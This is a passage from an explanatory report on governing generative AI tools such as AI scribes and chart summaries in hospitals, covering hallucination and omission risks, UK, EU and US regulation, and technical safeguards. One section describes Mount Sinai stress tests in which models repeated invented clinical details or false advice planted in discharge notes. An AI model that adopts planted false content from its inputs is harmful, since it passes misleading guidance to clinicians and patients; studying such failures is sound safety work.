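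A model that works in one hospital can perform poorly in another. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used commercial sepsis model that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it in 2021.

The hospital also has to decide how high a risk should trigger an alert. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the patient is developing sepsis, *B* the benefit of alerting staff if so, and *H* the harm of a false alarm, including the time it wastes. If the estimate is accurate, an alert does more good than harm on average when

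$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If a true alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 10%. Limited staff may push it higher, since nurses who receive more alerts than they can answer may start to ignore them.

At go-live, which Stanford calls "loud" deployment, staff see the alerts and act on them. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports on this stage for Sepsis Watch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes the design. The model, developed on 42,000 hospital stays, predicted every hour whether a patient would meet Duke's definition of sepsis within four hours. Clinicians, administrators and data scientists planned together what staff would do with the result. During the six-month pilot, an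 average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, according to the summary in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

Because an alert leads to a defined action, a hospital can also measure whether patients benefit. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared care in two emergency departments before and after they introduced a sepsis prediction model. Compliance with recommended sepsis care rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

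Once a model is in use, the hospital watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping diverge from the model's training data. Stanford's plans specify how often to measure performance and which metrics to use. They also cover whether staff follow the alerts and how poor the results must be before the team retrains or retires the model.

Few hospitals could simply copy such a process. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review that ran to March 2026, found 19 governance frameworks. Eighteen covered validation or evaluation and 16 covered monitoring, but only nine covered integration. The reviewers also scored each framework on how fully it addressed implementation, including resources and likely barriers. Seventeen scored 3 or less out of 7, including Duke's, which scored 2.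 One of the two that scored higher was University of Wisconsin Health's framework, described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). A process with a low score may still work well in the health system that developed it, but other hospitals would have to work out much of it for themselves.

### The same patient, with an alert and a summary

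In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old arrives in the emergency department with a fever, a cough and new confusion. The record lists a penicillin allergy and contains a letter from three weeks ago in which a doctor stopped the patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, after a bleed. The sepsis model estimates a 34% risk, and an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The admitting doctor opens an AI summary of the chart. The summary is 200 words long, well organised and mostly correct, but it includes two false statements, "Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation" and "No known drug allergies".

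A committee could have listed every possible output of the alert in advance, because the risk is a number from 0 to 100% and the screen either shows an alert or doesn't. The committee could then decide what the nurse should do in either case. Nobody can list all the summaries a language model might produce. *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention* (Ferreira Santos and Dores, 2026) draws the same contrast between heart-risk equations, which return a consistent number, and language models, which produce probable text.

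An AI-generated summary also has no threshold to adjust. If a predictive alert fires too often, the hospital can raise the cut-off and calculate the effect from past records. To make summaries more accurate, it has to change the instructions or the model and test again, and Asgari and colleagues found in their prompt experiments that a reasonable-looking change can multiply the errors. No committee can approve each output beforehand, so the corresponding control is to check an output's statements against the source.

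### No later outcome, and no single score

A sepsis prediction can be checked within hours against whether the patient met the hospital's definition of sepsis. Duke built its definition from data already in the record, so a computer can label each case and score thousands of predictions without anyone reading a chart. The labels are imperfect, partly because prompt treatment may prevent the deterioration that the model predicted, but they are easy to produce in large numbers.

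No later event labels the summary in this way. The patient's recovery wouldn't show that the allergy line was right, and if the doctor happened to choose an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, nothing that happened afterward would reveal the mistake. The evidence is in the record, but someone has to check the summary against it. This also limits silent trials, in which a hospital generates summaries that no clinician sees. Unless someone compares those summaries with the charts, the hospital will learn little more than that the software runs.

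The usual answer is to audit samples of the output. Kellogg and colleagues propose two tiers, in which LLM judges cheaply screen large numbers of outputs and people review the flagged ones. They add that the judges need their own validation and oversight, which gives the hospital another model to govern.

Performance figures pose a related problem. An alert can be wrong in only two ways, by missing a case or raising a false alarm. Stanford's assessments measure both, with figures such as the share of alerts that are correct and the share of true cases the model misses. Developers often combine such results into one accuracy score, which loses information but still allows a rough comparison of two sepsis models.

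A single accuracy score for summaries can hide how serious the errors are. Suppose one tool gives the wrong year for a patient's hip operation and another leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. If each summary contains 30 statements and one error, both tools are about 97% accurate, but only the second error endangers a patient who needs antibiotics within the hour. Hospitals therefore need to count hallucinations and omissions separately and grade them by severity.

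### One intended use and a stable version

Staff may apply a sepsis model to the wrong patients, but it can only estimate the risk of sepsis. The language model that wrote our patient's summary could also draft a discharge letter, translate it for the family and suggest a diagnosis. Kellogg and colleagues warn that individual staff may devise their own prompts and never report them to the hospital.

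The older process was too slow to review so many uses separately. Stanford's team had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month and aimed to bring three to five projects a year to deployment. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimated cost of over $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow, which justified careful selection, but that approach makes less sense when a clinician can create a new use in five minutes by writing a sentence of instructions.

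Kellogg and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's capabilities, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that depend on them. They imagine a hospital that uses one model for hospital-course summaries, visit notes and patients' discharge instructions. For each task, staff only occasionally report missing information. After pooling the reports, the hospital finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the input for all three tasks.

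The example is hypothetical, and pooling has a drawback because the same omission may be harmless in a summary for a specialist who knows the patient but dangerous in instructions the patient takes home. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. Pooled monitoring also works only for uses the hospital knows about, so a register of approved uses is the more basic control.

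The older process also assumed that the hospital would know which version of a model it was running. Some predictive models also change often, but Stanford's plans call for updates on a schedule the hospital sets or when a model performs poorly. Kellogg and colleagues point out that when a language model comes from an outside supplier, the hospital may not know when the supplier has changed the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A summary tool that passed its tests in March may behave differently in April, even if the hospital's patients and records have not changed.

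Researchers disagree about how much ordinary drift matters for language models. Kellogg and colleagues argue that a hospital can't assume the steady decline it would expect from a sepsis model, because nobody trained the language model on a particular population for a particular task. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Making shiny objects illuminating*, expect changes in coding and documentation to degrade language models that nobody updates. The disagreement is narrow, because Kellogg and colleagues also expect performance to vary with prompts, new medical knowledge and local conditions, and doubt only that decline is inevitable. A hospital can guard against problems from both model updates and changing conditions by requiring notice of updates in the contract and rerunning a fixed set of test cases after each update and at regular intervals.

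Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same request, as the Mount Sinai researchers found when they regenerated summaries. One good summary of our patient's chart is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, so testers need to run each case several times.

### Errors that do not look like errors

Predictive models' mistakes were not always obvious. A false sepsis alert looks exactly like a true one on the screen, but it sends the nurse to the patient, and the examination and blood tests may show that it was wrong. Staff also know that a 34% risk means that most such patients will not develop sepsis, even if people sometimes ignore that uncertainty.

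A summary, by contrast, discourages checking, because its purpose is to save the doctor from reading the chart. A false "No known drug allergies" has no percentage attached and looks the same as the correct sentences around it. A doctor who trusts it has no particular reason to open the allergy list. One who checks every line against the chart will catch the mistake but lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

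Omissions are even harder to notice. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe a fluent summary for a patient with breathlessness that leaves out a recent medication change and combines several unlikely diagnoses into one convincing account. The doctor may spend time checking those diagnoses and never think about the medication. The main control here is clinician review, with links from each statement to its source, but these links can't point to what the summary left out.

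### The case for extending governance

Several authors conclude that hospitals need to add to their existing governance. In a relatively early article, *Generative AI in healthcare*, Reddy (2024) warns that hallucinations could easily harm patients unless someone validates the output. Reddy recommends a governance committee, extensive testing, measures of the model's uncertainty and consistent expert oversight. Reddy also wants hospitals to list the possible harms before deployment, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and revise the estimates as the model and its uses change.

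Zhang and colleagues argue that language models complicate every stage of a hospital's process, from intake to monitoring, because their output varies, they tend to hallucinate, and their answers can be incomplete. Pan and colleagues write that governance should "extend rather than replicate" what hospitals built for rule-based decision support, the older software that shows a warning when a fixed condition is met.

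Their own extension adjusts the amount of checking to the risk. A use needs more review if an error would do serious harm, be hard to reverse, or could affect some groups of patients more than others, or if the output is uncertain or conflicts with the doctor's judgement. Hospitals would sort tasks into four tiers. Final diagnoses and chemotherapy doses would stay with the physician, while software could start routine follow-up reminders within set rules.

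The scheme puts summaries of a patient's medication history among the lower-risk tasks, which normally need only a brief check. Yet in the breathlessness example, a summary that omitted a medication change could mislead the doctor about the diagnosis. The scheme lets a hospital move a task to a stricter tier if the patient is unstable or the data are incomplete. But someone has to notice that the data are incomplete, and a fluent summary makes that difficult.

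These proposals rest mostly on argument. Pan and colleagues developed theirs from existing literature, without collecting data. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only nine involved real clinical use and nine described monitoring after deployment. The case that the old measurements don't fit free text is strong, but there is much less evidence that any particular new framework prevents harm.

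### Medical records already contained errors

One argument against treating hallucination as a new problem is that medical records written by people also contain errors. In a poll of 1,800 adults that Healthwatch England commissioned in March 2025, 23% had noticed mistakes or missing details in their records. pharmacy.biz's *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* gives the breakdown for those who had noticed a problem.

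| Problem noticed | Share of those who had noticed any |
|---|---|
| A diagnosed condition missing | 29% |
| Important medical history missing | 29% |
| Wrong personal details | 26% |
| Inaccurate information about medication | 16% |
| A condition the patient did not have | 9% |
| A treatment the patient never received | 9% |

The last two rows would count as hallucinations if an AI tool had written them. Each represents about 2% of everyone polled. Among those who had noticed a problem, 13% said they had missed important tests or treatment because of incorrect information, and 10% said they had received incorrect or inappropriate medication. The main causes, according to the survey, were inaccurate note-taking by staff and poor links between services.

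The poll can't show whether AI notes are better or worse. It counted people who had noticed any error in a record that might cover decades, while the audits of AI scribes count errors in single notes. Healthwatch also pointed out that patients can report only the errors they know about, so the true share is probably higher than 23%.

Other problems with generative AI resemble older ones in clinical documentation. Doctors have long copied text from one note to the next, which can preserve a mistaken diagnosis just as an AI summary can. Dictation can replace one drug name with another or drop a "no", and the resulting text may look normal. In the blinded comparison by Palm and colleagues, reviewers flagged hallucinations in physicians' notes too.

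A second objection is that focusing on hallucination may distract hospitals from other risks. Reddy lists inaccurate output as one of seven challenges, alongside biased training data, opacity and the legal and ethical problems of privacy and accountability. An accurate summary could still expose patient data to an outside company or be less complete for some groups of patients. Ferreira and Rosa found that only 18 of their 78 studies reported any analysis of bias and 26 described how they handled privacy or data. The counts by Asgari and colleagues suggest that omissions may also matter more in total than hallucinations.

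Governance for predictive models was itself incomplete. Stanford's reviewers noted that it was unclear what "safety testing" meant for their hospital-acquired sepsis model. Many health systems were still adapting to traditional AI when ChatGPT appeared, as Zhang and colleagues recall, so they had no mature process for hallucinations to disrupt.

### What is new in kind and what only in scale

The objections are right that false statements, missing facts, privacy breaches and unequal care all predate generative AI. A wrong allergy entry harms a patient just as much if a person typed it. Hospitals therefore have no good reason to judge AI text against an imaginary error-free record.

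Scale does change the problem, though. One doctor's bad habit mainly affects that doctor's patients, whereas a faulty update to a shared model could put the same kind of error into thousands of notes before anyone notices. But a hospital that finds the cause of a shared error may be able to fix it everywhere at once, which it can't do with the separate habits of a thousand doctors. Privacy, bias and copied text are also mostly familiar problems that can now spread faster, and existing committees already have some experience with them.

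Generative AI differs in kind from predictive models in how a hospital can establish that its output is reliable. Hospitals used to judge software by comparing a limited set of outputs with known results, and clinical writing largely by relying on a trained person who had seen the patient, signed the note and could answer questions about it. Most sentences in generated text have no later result to check them against. The text also ends up in a signed record, but the person who signs did not write it and may never have seen the evidence for a particular line. Neither method is enough by itself. Open-ended use makes this harder, because a hospital can't test a tool for tasks that it doesn't know staff are giving it.

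Unannounced updates and convincing errors are closer to differences of degree. Suppliers could already change predictive models, and doctors could already write plausible mistakes.

This helps explain why hospitals have kept much of the earlier structure but changed the tests within it. When Stanford's team assessed a GPT-4 tool for drafting replies to patients, it decided the usual usefulness simulation and financial projection were unnecessary. It did a partial assessment focused on ethics, and the project went on to a pilot. Callahan and colleagues present this as a sign that other kinds of use may need an adjusted process.

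Duke's oversight committee still keeps an inventory of AI tools and evaluates them at checkpoints from development or purchase through monitoring, according to Duke Health's *Empowering Safe, Fair, and Effective AI in Healthcare*. To evaluate language models, Duke researchers now also compare clinicians' feedback with automated measures of clarity, completeness and safety. In one study, Duke Health reports, the output did well on tone and readability but had gaps in completeness.

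## What regulators and accreditors require, and what they leave to hospitals

Regulators and accreditors leave hospitals to do most of the work of checking AI tools for hallucinations, under rules that are often voluntary or rely on self-assessment. Medical device law requires outside testing for some products, but it applies only to tools with a medical purpose, and suppliers sell most AI scribes as documentation software.

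### The test of intended purpose

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, or for a few related purposes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces this law, and its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, explains how the law applies to AI scribes.

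The manufacturer's claims in the labelling, instructions and promotional material, including websites and adverts, determine a product's intended purpose. A product isn't a medical device just because it contains a language model or is used in a hospital. The table gives six of the MHRA's nine examples.

| Product | Medical device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No | It only documents the conversation |
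| The same scribe, with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes | The manufacturer claims a medical purpose |
| Tool that drafts a discharge summary from the record and transcripts | No | It presents existing information for review |
| Tool that suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No | It matches spoken terms to codes |
| Scribe with an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes | The feature has a medical purpose, whatever the disclaimers say |
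| Agent that saves its own transcripts and orders tests without review | Yes | It makes clinical decisions and acts on them |

The first two products are identical in function and would hallucinate equally often, but only the second is a device.

One reason to ask about a product's purpose is that almost any hospital software, even a word processor, can affect care, so a test based on effects alone would classify most of it as medical devices. The MHRA's non-device examples also assume that a clinician will review the draft.

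But the test is based on a scribe's intended purpose, so it doesn't account for hallucinations, which are unintended. The halved paracetamol dose and the invented aspirin allergy could have changed a patient's treatment, yet the scribes that made these errors could still fall outside device law if their manufacturers intended them only to record what was said.

The MHRA calls hallucination "a well-known behaviour of GenAI" and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before relying on warnings. It also says that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, so a scribe does not become a diagnostic device just because it invents a diagnosis. The guidance does not cover how non-device products are handled, so its advice on hallucination puts little legal pressure on the makers of ordinary scribes.

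A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product from medical device law if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions meeting its definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered their product as one, relying instead on standard disclaimers.

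The same question applies to chat tools. Under the MHRA's approach, software that only gives clinicians reference information may fall outside the definition of a medical device, because clinicians still rely on their own knowledge. Software that analyses a patient's results and suggests a diagnosis is a device, particularly if it shows little of its reasoning. Manufacturers usually make no medical claims for general-purpose chatbots. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into one and asks for a diagnosis is using it for a medical purpose, but this doesn't change the manufacturer's intended purpose, so the hospital's own policy is the main control.

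### Whether scribes need Class I registration

British law classifies medical devices by risk. An independent body must certify products in Class IIa and above. For Class I, the lowest-risk class, the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. A scribe that counts as a device is in Class IIa if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. Otherwise it is generally in Class I.

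Sources conflict on whether an ordinary scribe needs Class I registration, mainly because the answer changed in July 2026.

NHS England first published its guidance on AI scribes on 27 April 2025, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. The guidance described summarisation by generative AI as "high functionality" that would probably make a scribe a medical device. Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, interpreted this to mean that scribes are medical devices when they produce summaries used for a medical purpose. According to SSLMCs, a body that represents GPs, NHS England told the health service in June 2025 not to use non-compliant scribes and said that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I status.

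The supplier registry, first published on 16 January 2026, applied the same rule. As of February, NHS England's notice inviting applications, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), required proof of Class I registration and of post-market surveillance (the manufacturer's monitoring of a device after sale).

The MHRA then published its guidance. On the same day, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to NHS leaders, confirmed that products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft correspondence or suggest codes for a clinician's review are not regulated as devices. NHS England also reissued the registry notice that morning, without Class I registration in the list of what suppliers must demonstrate.

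An ordinary AI scribe does not need Class I registration, but one that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device and must meet the requirements of its class.

NHS England's documents still contain traces of the old rule. The opening paragraph of the reissued notice says that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". Under the third version of the scribe guidance, suppliers need MHRA registration only "as applicable", but the appendix still says that summarisation would probably make a product a device. These passages are misleading on their own. The MHRA's guidance is the better authority because the MHRA is the regulator and its guidance addresses this exact case.

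Class I registration never meant that anyone outside the company had tested a scribe for hallucinations, so the change matters less than it may seem. Registration did give the manufacturer a legal duty to monitor the product after sale. If a scribe isn't a device, a hospital that wants the supplier to report errors and updates should require this in the contract.

### What NHS organisations must do themselves

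Some safety rules apply whether or not a product is a medical device. NHS England tells suppliers to follow the clinical safety standard DCB0129, and NHS organisations that deploy the product to follow DCB0160. Under DCB0160, a hospital prepares a hazard log of the ways the tool could harm patients and a safety case explaining why it believes it has reduced those risks enough.

The hospital should also appoint a clinical safety officer, train staff and make sure users approve outputs before anyone acts on them. Once the scribe is in use, the hospital should audit the notes it produces and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These rules also apply during pilots, which can last at most four months.

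The guidance's short list of hazards covers hallucinations and omissions under "output errors", incorrect information or context, and missing critical information, though it does not use the word hallucination. It also gives the example of a scribe that records a patient's hypothetical statement as a confirmed diagnosis. Hospitals should ask the supplier for evidence on errors and omissions, but the guidance sets no maximum rate. Published rates depend so much on the counting method that a single national limit would mean little without a standard test.

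Hospitals still need to make these checks when a supplier is on the registry. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026 and stated that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance and decisions. Under the February notice, suppliers submit a document on their model's accuracy and limits, and demonstration videos of up to three minutes for each capability. NHS England's procurement hub reviews the videos and checks that the application is complete. A supplier could pass without anyone independently measuring how often its scribe hallucinates.

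Under the July letter, boards should also make sure that staff know outputs may contain inaccuracies and that the organisation considers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. Contracts should let the hospital audit the supplier and should cover product changes, including updates to the AI model. The hospital also needs a way to review new functions, because an update that adds suggested diagnoses could turn a documentation tool into a medical device.

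A hospital that neglects these responsibilities mainly risks liability. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) quotes the June 2025 warning that liability for non-compliant scribes would fall on the local trust, practice or individual clinician. NHS England warns in its guidance that a trust may be liable even if the product is compliant, because the trust can't hand its duty of care to a supplier. There is little case law so far. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may also check whether a provider has introduced the technology safely and trained its staff.

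### Objections to the MHRA's position

In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the guidance. But BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the decision relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

The most detailed objection is in the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The college argues that scribes don't only transcribe but also select what is important enough to include in a summary. If a doctor bases a diagnosis on that summary, it argues, the scribe has supported a decision "in all but name". The college also objects that similar products may face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. It warns that a serious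 failure later could lead to much tighter restrictions.

The college is right that summarising involves judgement. In the demyelination case that Healthwatch collected, the loss of one word reversed a test result. But bringing every scribe into Class I would mostly restore registration and the manufacturer's duty to monitor. To require an independent assessment before sale, the government would have to put scribes in a higher class or change what Class I requires. Either change could delay tools that save clinicians time, and nobody knows how many errors the assessment would prevent.

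The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, may provide more evidence. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), it says it has begun investigating AI scribes in hospitals, where it considers the safety implications "not fully understood".

### What the National Commission recommended

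The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The commission reported on 10 September 2026, six weeks after the guidance on scribes. It recommended that the MHRA should consider regulating software by function (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). Two identical scribes could then be treated the same way, but they would not necessarily both be medical devices, since the MHRA could decide that summarising is a low-risk function.

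The Commission also thinks that so many AI products are self-declared as Class I that regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses this problem.

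The Commission proposes staged authorisation for products that are devices, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation by performing well with real patients. Monitoring would continue while the device was in use, and the public could search for safety information about it. The MHRA would also gain stronger powers, which HTN says include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

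Staged authorisation suits language models better than a single test before sale, because their output varies and suppliers update them. But most of these measures would apply to ordinary scribes only if the definition of a medical device changed. Two of the wider recommendations could help sooner: that contracts state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the healthcare provider controls, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden, and that health organisations be more open with patients about AI in their care.

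All of this is advice, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a cross-government response will follow. Until then, hospitals have to work with the July position.

### The European Union

EU device law, which applies in Northern Ireland too, also defines a medical device by its intended purpose, but it has stricter rules for software that qualifies. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. A tool that only documents a conversation may still not count as a device.

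The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that need this outside assessment. Manufacturers must manage risks, achieve suitable accuracy and make human oversight possible, while hospitals must follow the instructions and monitor the system in use. The requirements refer to accuracy, not hallucination. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU legislators have moved to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

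### The FDA and decision-support software

In the US, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended use, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes several kinds, including administrative software and, under certain conditions, electronic patient records. Suppliers generally treat AI scribes as documentation tools covered by these exclusions, so hospitals can buy them without prior FDA review.

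The Act also excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

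The fourth condition is awkward for language models because a chat tool can give a reason and a citation with every answer, but it can also invent both. To review the basis for an answer, a doctor would have to open the source and check that the tool described it correctly, rather than just read the explanation and find it sensible.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense for a well-established treatment, but doctors have less reason to question a single confident answer than a list they have to choose from.

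Generative AI products that count as devices must meet the FDA's device requirements, and a company that sells one without the necessary authorisation risks a warning letter or court action. In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to evaluate such products. The FDA's background paper listed hallucination as a risk, but it was written for discussion and is not binding. The FDA's rules for manufacturers also don't cover how a hospital should check an AI scribe that is not a device.

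### Duties on US hospitals and clinicians

The federal government addresses hospitals more directly through the SAFER (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience) Guides, which are checklists for using electronic health records safely. The 2025 edition has eight guides, on subjects such as system management, patient identification and test results. They are organised around the record system rather than kinds of AI error, but a hospital can use them to ask who is responsible for software inside the record and how staff report its faults.

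From 2026, hospitals in Medicare's programme for electronic records must confirm each year that they have assessed themselves against all eight guides. A hospital that can't do so risks a smaller annual increase in its Medicare payments. Hospitals don't have to follow every recommendation, so one can meet the requirement and still have weak controls on its AI scribe.

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices to label messages to patients about their clinical information if generative AI wrote them. The messages must also explain how to reach a human. Licensed facilities and clinics that break the rule face enforcement under their licensing laws, and doctors who break it are subject to the state's medical boards.

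The law does not require a disclaimer on a message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. This is reasonable if the review is careful, because the clinician has then taken responsibility for the content. But the law does not define how thorough the review must be, so a doctor who skims a drafted reply and misses an invented instruction can still send it without a disclaimer. The patient then has less reason to question it. The law also does not mention hallucination or require anyone to measure errors.

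### The Joint Commission's guidance

The broadest US advice to hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. In September 2025 they published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers predictive models as well as generative tools and has seven elements:

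1. policies and a governance structure for AI
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and limits on data use
4. ongoing monitoring of quality
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

None of the seven is specifically about hallucination, but the fourth and fifth are the most relevant because a hospital that checks a sample of its AI notes and shares what goes wrong may find errors that individual clinicians miss. Blinded reporting removes details that would identify the hospital, which should make hospitals more willing to report.

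The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. The two organisations said they would add practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance could still become influential, because accreditors' advice often shapes what hospitals regard as normal practice, and Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions.

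Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen have criticised the approach for leaving hospitals with demanding, expensive work that smaller ones may struggle to afford. The problem is worse for tools that no regulator has examined, because each hospital has to repeat much of the same testing.

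## Technical safeguards inside the tool

Hospitals have fewer errors to find if the tool prevents them or catches them before a clinician sees the draft. Some safeguards control what the model receives, some control how it writes, and some check the finished text. These safeguards matter most for allergies and medication, which accounted for the largest group of verified failures in Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes.

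### Restricting the task and the prompt

The easiest safeguard to add is a careful prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the transcript or record. A developer can use it to limit the tool to one task, such as summarising a consultation, and to forbid the tool from suggesting diagnoses. The prompt can also set the note's headings and tell the model to write a phrase such as "not discussed" under any heading the source doesn't cover.

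A prompt changes how likely each continuation is but rules none out, so the output is still free text. A prompt's effects are also hard to predict, as Asgari and colleagues found when one reasonable-looking change multiplied the errors.

Ordinary software can enforce a few limits more firmly. If the appointment system lists a visit as a telephone call, the tool could remove the examination heading before the model starts writing. A range check would catch a body temperature of 13.7°C. These rules work every time, but only for errors that somebody anticipated.

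### A one-line warning

The best-known test of a protective prompt is *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers gave six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a made-up disease, sign or laboratory test. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of outputs, depending on the model.

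The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The average error rate fell from 66% to 44%. This is a reduction of one third, though a senior author describes it as cutting the errors "nearly in half". Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, made no significant difference. That makes sense, because if the most likely continuation is wrong, removing chance only makes the model write it more consistently.

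The same group has since tested newer models. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) retested the method on GPT-5, and a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI gives the rates. In a larger Mount Sinai-led experiment from September 2026, brief reminders helped 19 of 20 models (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*).

| Models | What counted as a failure | Without warning | With warning |
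|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, average | Accepting an invented detail | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o alone | Accepting an invented detail | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Accepting an invented detail | 65% | 7.7% |
| 20 models, 2026 | Making a potentially harmful choice | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because it measures how models responded to prepared clinical instructions. GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor by default, but much better with the warning. A hospital therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer, and has to test the model with the prompt it will use.

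All 300 cases in the original test contained an invented detail, so a model that flagged everything as doubtful would have scored perfectly. The test can't show whether the warning also makes models flag rare diseases that do exist, which would be a problem in a tool that summarises charts.

### Supplying the patient's record

Many tools can take the patient's name, sex, visit date, medication list and allergies straight from the EHR, so the model has fewer details to infer. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the failure rate would have been about six percentage points lower without the invented identities and dates.

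Giving a model more of a patient's record can make its answers less accurate. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) tested BioMistral, a small medical language model, on 962 questions about real discharge summaries. It answered 74.1% correctly when the patient had one summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. BioMistral can read only about 4,000 word pieces at a time, so larger models should handle three documents much better, but a patient with a long illness may have hundreds.

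The record can also be wrong. In a follow-up published in February 2026, the Mount Sinai group sent more than a million prompts to nine models. Some prompts contained real discharge summaries to which the researchers had added one piece of false advice. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the altered note for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet recommended cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. A senior author concluded that the wording of a claim affects the models more than whether it is correct.

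It is less clear what a summary tool should do with such a note. Omitting the advice without saying so would misreport the record, while repeating it as a recommendation could harm the patient. The best output would attribute the advice to the note and mark it as doubtful. To do this, the tool would have to copy the note accurately and have some medical knowledge.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

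When a record is too long to supply in full, or a question is about medicine in general, the tool can search for relevant text before writing. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually works as follows.

1. Software splits the record or a set of guidelines into short passages.
2. A second, smaller model converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
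3. The tool converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are most similar.
4. The language model receives those passages with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

A common measure of similarity compares the directions of the two lists, treated as arrows *q* for the question and *d* for the passage:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

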